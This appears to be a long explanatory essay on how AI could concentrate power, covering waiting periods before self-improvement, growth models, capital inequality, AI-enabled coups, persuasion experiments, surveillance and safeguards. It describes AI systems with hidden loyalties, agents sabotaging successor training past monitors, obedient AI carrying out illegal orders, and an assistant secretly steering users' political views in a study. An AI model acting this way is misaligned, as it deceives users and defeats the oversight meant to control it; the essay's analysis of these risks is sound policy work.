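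Restricted access also gives power to whoever chooses the users. They decide which banks, and perhaps which countries, can protect themselves first, and outsiders can't easily check their reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had shown AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He proposed that the US government be able to block a model that independent tests show to be too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism.

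If a government blocked only the sale of a model, the company that built it would be its only user. The rule would protect the public from criminals but widen the internal-external gap. Amodei has since argued that the government should also be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

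### Would a waiting period help?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible laws for frontier AI, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic will try a voluntary period of 14 days.

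Critics mostly object that a 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days. Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lower estimate. The group's model predicts that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay that by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The effect is probably so small because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

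These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

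Amodei's waiting period wouldn't give anyone outside the company access to a new model. The company could keep the model secret for 90 days, use it in the meantime for everything except AI research, and then use it to build its successor without ever releasing it. Patel's proposed amendment would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

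Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January. Under Patel's rule, it could start using the model for AI research on 1 April, after everyone else had had access for three months. If the successor were ready on 1 July, the company could keep it private, but couldn't use it to build a third model until 90 days after releasing it. A company in a hurry to build better models would therefore want to release each one quickly. But a company that only wanted to use its best model for trading or hacking could keep it secret for as long as it liked.

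The most obvious objection to Patel's proposal is that it would give criminals access to dangerous models. He would let companies take the time they need to build safeguards. If they still can't trust a model enough to release it to the public, he argues, they shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one either. Monitors that can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon won't catch agents sabotaging the next model's training.

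This argument is convincing if the worry is that the model will act on its own goals, but weaker if the worry is about its users. A model that does exactly what people tell it could be quite safe with a few hundred supervised researchers and very dangerous with millions of strangers. Making it safe for the public is therefore partly a separate task, which may take a long time. But people concerned about power concentration also worry about an obedient model that only a few insiders can use, so criminal misuse isn't the only risk to consider.

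The public might also get a more limited system than the company keeps. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for its research if it released Fable to the public. He also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Even after a release, the company could run far more AI than its customers because it would have far more computing power. A law requiring release would also have to define what counts as one, or a company could comply while charging a price that hardly anyone can pay.

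Patel hopes that 90 days of public use would also help show whether a model is safe. AdamYedidia likes the amendment but doubts that 90 days without incident would show much about whether a model can safely build its successor. Customers mostly ask for help with their own work, and a model could do that well for three months without facing the incentives or opportunities to misbehave that it would have when training the next model in a data centre.

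## When an early advantage grows and when it fades

A company that is three months ahead in AI this year might be a year ahead by 2030, or its rivals might have caught up. Its lead can bring in money, data and better tools that speed up its growth, but others can copy what it does. The same is true of a trading firm or an army that uses AI better than its rivals.

### A model of growth and imitation

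Suppose a leader and a follower start with equal resources, such as money, computing power or skilled staff. The leader's resources grow by 20 per cent a year and the follower's by 10 per cent. After ten years the leader has about 2.4 times as much as the follower, and the ratio keeps growing.

Now suppose the follower can copy the leader. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's resources divided by the follower's, so that *x* is 0 when they are equal. The leader's faster growth adds *d* to *x* each year. At these growth rates, *d* is ln 1.2 − ln 1.1, or about 0.087. Imitation removes a share *c* of the gap each year, so the yearly change in *x* is

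*d* − *cx*.

While the gap is small, the follower has little to copy, so the gap widens. As it widens, imitation removes more of it each year, until at *x* = *d*/*c* imitation removes as much as the leader's advantage adds. If *c* is 0.25, the leader ends up with about 1.4 times the follower's resources and never gets further ahead.

A lead can also speed up the leader's growth. If this adds *kx* to the gap each year, the gap's yearly change becomes *d* + *kx* − *cx*. The gap still levels off at *d*/(*c* − *k*) if *k* is smaller than *c*, but it grows faster and faster if *k* is larger than *c*. The table gives the leader's resources as a multiple of the follower's.

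| *c* | *k* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 18 | No limit |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | No limit |

The leads in the second and third rows are almost the same after five years, but only one levels off. The size of an early lead is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

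How the leader got ahead matters less than the values of *k* and *c*. If both sides would otherwise grow equally fast and *k* is 0, a threefold lead shrinks to 1.3-fold within five years at *c* = 0.25. If *k* exceeds *c*, even a small lead that came from luck keeps growing.

In reality, *k* and *c* change over time, and nobody has measured them well. People who expect an early lead in AI to become permanent mostly think *k* is larger than *c*, and those who expect it to fade think the opposite. A lead that levels off can still matter, because in a contest that strongly rewards small differences, having 1.4 times a rival's resources is enough to win almost every time.

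### Profit that buys computing power

The most familiar way for a lead to reinforce itself is through revenue. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a company with more computing power can build better models. Those models attract customers, whose payments help buy the next generation of computing power.

Large companies also have lower costs per customer. Training a frontier model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, and a large company can divide the training cost among more customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. When costs rise this fast, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies.

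Suppose each company has to build a new model every year for $1 billion, and customers together pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. Ten companies can share the market and break even. If the cost of a model triples each year while that $10 billion doubles, the market has room for four companies after two years and just one after five. If both triple, it still has room for ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

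Price competition weakens this loop because it leaves the leader with less profit to reinvest. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers in late 2024 thought AI companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Followers can also raise money from investors before they make a profit. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, though few people can spend as much as Musk.

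Two years later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that competition among AI companies had kept access relatively broad, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). This is evidence that no company has dominated the market so far. But Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before most competitors gave up and one or a few companies dominated. Investors paid for those losses because they hoped to back the eventual winner.

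### Data and talent

People who use an AI product show its maker where it fails, and the maker can use that data to train the next version. A better product then attracts more users, who provide more data.

Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters but is not the main source of improvement in AI models. They also see much weaker network effects in AI than in earlier digital platforms. A social network becomes more useful to a person when their friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people using it.

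Extra data also tends to become less valuable. Suppose a leader with 4 million examples gets 5 per cent of answers wrong and a follower with 1 million gets 10 per cent wrong. If each halves its error rate by quadrupling its data, the leader will get 2.5 per cent wrong and the follower 5 per cent. The leader still has four times as much data, but the gap between their error rates has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 2.5, and customers may stop noticing it. Korinek and Vipra cite work by Gans showing that data can even help the company that is behind if the value of extra data declines quickly enough.

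New companies may find it harder to get data than the leaders did. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. AI companies can replace some of this material with text from their own models, but that takes computing power, and the leaders have more of it.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public ones, which would be surprising if user data gave the largest companies a decisive advantage.

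Customers may stay with an AI company even when its product is no longer better. Marciniak notes that a business that has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's AI has to redo much of that work to switch. In late 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, although several had models of similar quality.

Leaders attract talented people as well as customers. Researchers want to work with other strong researchers and with enough computing power to build frontier models, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. This leaves fewer researchers at universities to train the next generation.

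The same movement of talent can also help followers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. But money often draws people to the leaders instead. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller AI company, Inflection, as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals. These examples are from 2024 or earlier, and human talent may matter less as AI does more of the research. A company with fewer researchers also has fewer people who could take what they know to a rival.

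### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company with better internal models develops its next model faster. This widens its lead only if rivals don't have equally good tools. If rivals can buy each model soon after its maker starts using it, they speed up too, so the loop's benefit to the leader depends largely on how far its internal models are ahead of the ones it sells.

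The loop also weakens if research gets harder. Suppose each new model makes research 30 per cent faster, but the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work. Each generation then takes about 8 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If each new model makes research only 10 per cent faster, each generation takes about 9 per cent longer than the last.

It is hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth, even with OpenAI's count of agent hours. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

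That result is evidence that agents couldn't yet replace researchers, but it doesn't rule out a strong feedback loop, because much of the work of improving AI, such as making training code run faster, is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, and AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures suggest that the result may not hold for long.

Even a temporary loop could give the leader years in which to use its advantage. Suppose that in the model, AI research raises *k* from 0 to 1.25 for five years, while *c* stays at 0.25. At the end of the five years, the leader has about 15 times the follower's resources. If *k* then drops back to 0, the lead fades, but the ratio is still about 2.5 after another five years.

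Korinek and Vipra suggest governments could weaken the loop by making companies share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the best models. Patel's proposed 90 days of public access would do something similar. Both proposals would help followers, including any who might misuse what they receive.

### Whether owners of capital pull ahead

People who own capital might also pull ahead of everyone else. Capital is everything besides labour that people use to produce things, such as machines and buildings. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

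Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. As long as machines need people to operate them, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. So if rich people keep buying machines, the return on machines falls and wages rise. This has historically kept the owners' share of income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 per cent.

If AI and robots could do all the work, extra machines would not need extra workers, so the return on capital would no longer fall as owners accumulated more of it. Nearly all income would eventually go to those owners. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year, and one reinvests all the earnings while the other spends half of them. After 50 years, the first fortune is about ten times as large as the second. This corresponds to the case in the model where *c* is 0 and the gap grows without limit.

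Larger fortunes may also earn higher returns, which adds a *k*. Trammell and Patel report that private companies, in which small investors usually can't buy shares, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They expect many of the fastest-growing AI companies to stay private while their value rises most. But they note that AI could make it easier for small investors to pool their money and get similar returns.

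Many people would start with little or nothing to reinvest. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect shares to gain much more from automation than ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

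Poorer countries could lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years, they have on average grown faster than the richest ones, partly by importing equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If production no longer needed workers, a country would need capital of its own to benefit.

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. In the model, such a tax would work like *c*, because it would take more from the leader as the gap grew. Owners could avoid a tax in only one country by investing elsewhere. If returns are 5 per cent a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If returns are 100 per cent, the investor needs at most a year.

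All of this depends on machines becoming a good enough substitute for people. Trammell and Patel don't predict when that will happen, and they acknowledge that labour's share could even rise if AI made the economy much more productive but people were still needed for important work. In the study of GitHub developers, AI output and human effort were still strong complements in 2026. If that were true of the whole economy, the spiral wouldn't have started.

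In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) separates the essay's claim that labour's share will fall to zero from its claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He complains that the debate mixes up several issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Dos Capital*, writing that people in economic debates over AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

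Even automating every task might not give the owners of capital all the income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, model an economy that approaches full automation and derive a condition that determines whether all income goes to those owners. Their model supports a tax-funded basic income as a remedy. This would help people without capital live well, but would spread ownership less than Trammell and Patel's tax.

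This argument is about who owns AI systems and computing power, rather than who directs them. An operator who rents a thousand agents may earn a lot at first, but if the owner of the computing power can raise the rent, the owner may end up with much of the gain.

### The fall in labour's share of US income

American workers' share of income fell in the second quarter of 2026 to its lowest since records began in 1947. It was 52.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had been 53.7 per cent a quarter earlier and 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*.

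The Commerce Department instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. That share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

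These figures fit the idea that AI is moving income from workers to owners, but they don't show that AI caused the fall. Most of the decline since 2000 happened long before today's AI systems. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labour's share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Phillips also reports that workers' bargaining position has weakened a lot in the past five years or so, which could lower their share with or without AI.

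There is also little sign that AI has replaced many workers. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr said in November it had displaced relatively few people so far, although it seemed to be replacing labour in some sectors, especially the work of younger and less experienced people. AI could still have helped lower labour's share of income, which can fall without job losses if companies that sell chips and computing power make very large profits.

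### How followers catch up

Competitors caught up quickly with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That September, GPT-4 still had a significant lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 AI companies had models that users rated higher than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra.

OpenAI had kept improving its models in the meantime, but Google had nearly caught up. The ratings imply that users would prefer OpenAI's newest model to the original GPT-4 about 71 per cent of the time, but to Google's best model only about 55 per cent of the time.

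Copying may have become harder since then. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most AI companies were fairly open about how they designed their models, but competition has made them more secretive. However, falling prices and open-weight models let followers use good AI without working out how to build it.

A follower that copies a leader's model doesn't get the leader's customers or data centres, and it may depend on the same suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that the chip company Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Marciniak warns that a few companies can control the computing power behind AI models even when customers have several models to choose from.

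Governments can help followers by making it easier for customers to switch. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards, so that a business can replace one company's model with another's without rewriting its software. They also discuss treating AI companies like electricity suppliers, which have to offer similar customers the same terms. Such a rule might have prevented OpenAI from giving a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4 while their competitors waited. Regulators can also stop a leader from buying a promising follower.

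Some rules have the opposite effect. Privacy laws that limit how companies share people's data protect users but also make it harder for a newcomer to get the data a dominant company already has. Governments may accept a lower *c* in exchange for more privacy.

### Organisations that change slowly

A leader with much better AI may still have to wait for other people to change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think society should look for ways to make trials faster and more efficient.

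Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, quotes their claim that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

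*ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that this is the wrong question, and that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology.

Slow change narrows the eventual gap only if it holds back the leader more than the followers. It lowers *d* and *k* by holding back the leader, but it also lowers *c*, because followers have to reorganise before they can copy the leader. If slow change halves both *d* and *c* in the simplest version of the model, the leader still ends up with 1.4 times the follower's resources, but takes about twice as long to get there.

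AI could easily help an early leader adapt, because an organisation made up mostly of AI agents has fewer people to reorganise. A bank with 50,000 employees has to retrain them, rewrite its procedures and persuade managers who may lose their jobs. Fifty people who direct AI agents can make many of the same changes by giving the agents new instructions. When Groth added a layer of coordinating agents to his one-person software business, he had no staff to persuade.

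Followers could be new companies made mostly of AI too, as long as they can get models as good as the leader's. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If the leading AI companies instead kept their best models to themselves, they could reorganise quickly while everyone else had to use weaker AI.

A company with few employees still faces delays from outside the company. A drug company with ten employees and a million AI agents, for example, has to wait for patients to go through a trial. These delays are much shorter for work that needs little from outsiders, such as searching for flaws in other people's software or using AI to build better AI.

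## How an advantage becomes control over other people

A company that replaces most of its staff with AI agents can reorganise quickly, but it loses the people who might have refused to carry out an order. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to carry out their plans. A president needs soldiers, civil servants and tax collectors, and a factory owner needs workers. Any of them can resign, strike, refuse or warn the public. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

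An illegal plan is much more likely to get everyone's cooperation if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 go along with it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the plan needs only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent.

This check is less reliable than the calculation suggests because people watch what others do. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. If they believe a coup will succeed anyway, they may go along with it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions because they kept the rest of the army from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

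If AI agents replace 95 of the 100 people, only five people remain who might refuse the plotter's order. The agents could refuse too, but a thousand copies of one model will probably all respond in much the same way. Whether they refuse then depends mostly on the few people who trained the model, instead of the many who would have received the order. A coup could be harder to carry out than it is today if the model was trained well to refuse illegal orders, but if it was trained to obey one leader, only the five remaining people could refuse.

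AI has begun, on a small scale, to reduce the number of people an army needs. The Maven targeting system let about 20 people do work that once took more than 2,000, so fewer people are in a position to object to a target. But armies still need people to fight, and governments still need people to run courts, police forces and ministries.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. It worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots that replace soldiers. Its argument has three main premises: AI workforces could be loyal to one leader, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and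 a few people could have exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader even if nobody was planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state formally commands the armed forces, so it seems reasonable for the robots to obey him. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots will then obey illegal orders that could help him seize power.

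That scenario needs AI and robots well beyond those of 2026, because robots can't replace soldiers until they can do soldiers' jobs, however little they cost. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

AI agents can already do much of the reading and checking that government office staff do. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they don't have enough people to enforce every rule. With cheap AI agents, a tax office could check everyone's returns much more thoroughly, or only those of the president's opponents. Human officials might resign over such an instruction or leak it to a newspaper, but obedient agents would carry it out.

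Hidden loyalties are the most speculative part of the argument. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to build one, because few colleagues would be around to notice once AI does most AI research. In April 2025, it described AI systems trained to deceive their users as basic and easy to catch. A hidden loyalty could put someone in power only if it survived testing and governments or armies gave the AI system a lot of control. OpenAI's researchers still intervened in many of their agents' longer tasks in 2026, so at least that company had not yet removed people from the research process.

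AI companies already have exclusive access to their newest models, but it is much less clear whether any of these models gives them a decisive advantage. The model that found the attack on HAWK was very good at one kind of codebreaking, but hackers could seize a country's military only if it depended on AI-controlled weapons and they could take over many of them at once. Secretly building a private army would require robotic factories, because today the work would take many people a long time and somebody would notice.

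Forethought accepts that groups could keep each other in check if everyone had the same AI capabilities. It expects the risk to be highest when one developer is far ahead, but still serious when several are close together. Competition between AI companies probably protects people better against a company than against a government. Five companies with similar models can each look for signs that another is attempting something dangerous, but they have no armies of their own to stop someone who uses their AI in an army that obeys only that person.

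A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against its user. Taking over a government building is not enough to govern. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a successful coup might still leave a new ruler far from full control. As long as the ruler needs people to run the economy, those people can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, strikes would lose most of their force.

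### Becoming richer than everyone else

Seizing institutions is one of three routes to extreme power concentration that 80,000 Hours describes. Another is becoming so rich that institutions no longer matter much. In September 2025, no company earned as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. Suppose a company did earn 1 per cent, and its income grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 per cent. It would earn half the world's income after about 13 years, and 99 per cent after about 26.

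For this to happen, the company would have to keep its technology to itself for decades while rivals failed to copy it and governments failed to tax the company or break it up. 80,000 Hours calls all its economic scenarios quite speculative, including one in which the leader in AI claims resources in space before anyone else can get there.

A company could gain political influence long before its economic output exceeded the rest of the world's. Governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. If most tax came from a few AI companies instead, that reason would weaken. Similarly, governments that rely on oil or minerals rather than taxpayers for revenue have often become less accountable to their citizens. People could still vote, but a government might worry more about the companies leaving than about losing an election.

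Wealth has not always given its owners the power to rule. It does so only if it also buys force or obedience. A rich company relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to protect its data centres, and the state can take away its licences. In Forethought's scenario about an AI company with vast wealth, the government tries to break the company up, and its chief executive has robots build thousands of armed drones in response. Without those drones, the company would have been very rich but still subject to the law.

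Gaining control through economic growth favours the few, since only one country or company can outgrow all the others combined. Economic and political power also reinforce each other, because a rich group can pay for political influence and a group in government can steer money to its friends.

### Whether AI can change enough minds

The remaining route is to weaken people's ability to understand what is happening and act together to stop it. Most people would lose out if power became extremely concentrated, so they have good reason to resist. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy, the speed of AI progress, biased AI advisers and campaigns of persuasion could stop them from doing so. It calls this the least studied of the three routes, but researchers have since measured parts of it.

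*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion up to mid-2025, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

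Having the largest model gave only a modest advantage. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also improved a small open-weight model by having another AI model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time. This raised its effect from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was larger than the open-weight model alone. The experiment still suggests that many competing groups will have persuasive AI. That may not be good for public debate, because the methods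 that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The participants were paid to talk about politics, which few people do with a chatbot in their spare time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

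One group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, each person in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of secret persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Their estimate for the secret persuasion is 1 point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

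The secret campaign mostly failed because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the share had reached 60 per cent, which was still low for people paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But the increase also shows that whoever designs an assistant's home page can influence what people talk about with it.

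The effect was larger when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. This test may be a better guide to what happens when people ask an AI how to vote or whether to support a new law. If so, a company with a popular assistant could have an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, even if their models are equally persuasive.

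The company would also risk getting caught. In May 2025, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. A subtler assistant might go unnoticed, but in the experiment a subtle approach had a very small effect. Neither experiment tested an assistant that left out important facts, or a campaign aimed at a few legislators. A group trying to take power may need to persuade only those few, although legislators also have staff and opponents who can argue the other side.

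### Watching everyone

AI surveillance favours governments and large companies more clearly than persuasion does, because it needs access to people's messages, movements or bank records that ordinary citizens don't have.

Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 10 million people who each send 50 a day. If one official can read 4,000 messages a day, the government needs 125,000 officials, some of whom will have friends or relatives among the people they watch. An AI system that reads each message for 0.04 cents, about what it cost in mid-2026 to answer a PhD-level science question, would do the same work for $200,000 a day.

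The system would wrongly flag some harmless messages. If it flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce about 5 million false alarms a day, which would take 1,250 officials to check. The need to check would protect people most where courts already protect them, because a government that has to prove its accusations in court would need those officials and many more, whereas one that only wants to frighten people could skip the checking.

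Forethought's argument about surveillance rests on cheap labour and does not measure how AI surveillance has affected political opposition. Citizens can also use AI to watch their government, for example by searching public spending records for signs of corruption, though this search depends on the government continuing to publish those records.

### What safeguards would cost

Forethought proposes rules for how AI companies, governments and armies use AI, and ways to enforce them. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. No single person would control enough military AI to stage a coup. Inside AI companies, the rules would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Companies would keep records of how everyone uses the strongest models and have security that even the chief executive can't bypass. These controls would slow down research, which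 makes them unpopular in a race, and they require someone with the power to say no to the chief executive.

Training models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power is difficult because a request's purpose is rarely clear from the request alone. Lobbying is legal, and a person looking for security flaws may want to fix them. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about which orders are lawful.

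Even a very accurate model can refuse many more proper orders than illegitimate ones. Suppose one order in a million is part of an attempted coup, and a military AI system refuses 99 per cent of such orders but also 0.1 per cent of proper ones. It would refuse about 1,000 proper orders for every illegitimate one. An army at war might not accept that. It could have people review refusals, but then those people could approve the order for a coup. Forethought therefore also wants AI companies to keep records and look for suspicious patterns over time, which reduces users' privacy.

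Outside auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties. To do this well, they would need access to its internals, its training data and preferably its training code. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access could leak them. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

A government can buy AI from several companies, so that one company's hidden loyalties or security flaws don't affect all the AI it uses. This costs more, because staff have to test several systems and make them work together. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that refuses to do something.

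Sharing the strongest capabilities with legislators, auditors and eventually the public would make it harder for one group to get far ahead. It would also give more people the chance to misuse those capabilities. Proposals to make companies release their internal models have the same problem.

Some safeguards protect against one group by strengthening another. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight makes it harder for AI companies to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. It also warns that publicity about the danger could inspire ambitious people to try to seize power, or start a race between groups to seize it first.

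A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people should support limits while they don't know who will end up in control, though this is less persuasive to someone who already expects to win.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested one of these safeguards, contracts that limit what a government does with AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

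The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the negotiations broke down. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

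Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, "all lawful uses" could include uses that legislators would have banned had they foreseen them. A supplier that refuses to take part acts as a check on power, as a conscientious official might have, and it may be the only one able to refuse once AI has replaced the officials.

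The government's case also concerns unchecked power, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over its lawful uses. Anthropic's two limits may be popular, but another company could use the same kind of control to favour one party or one side in a war. Anthropic itself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

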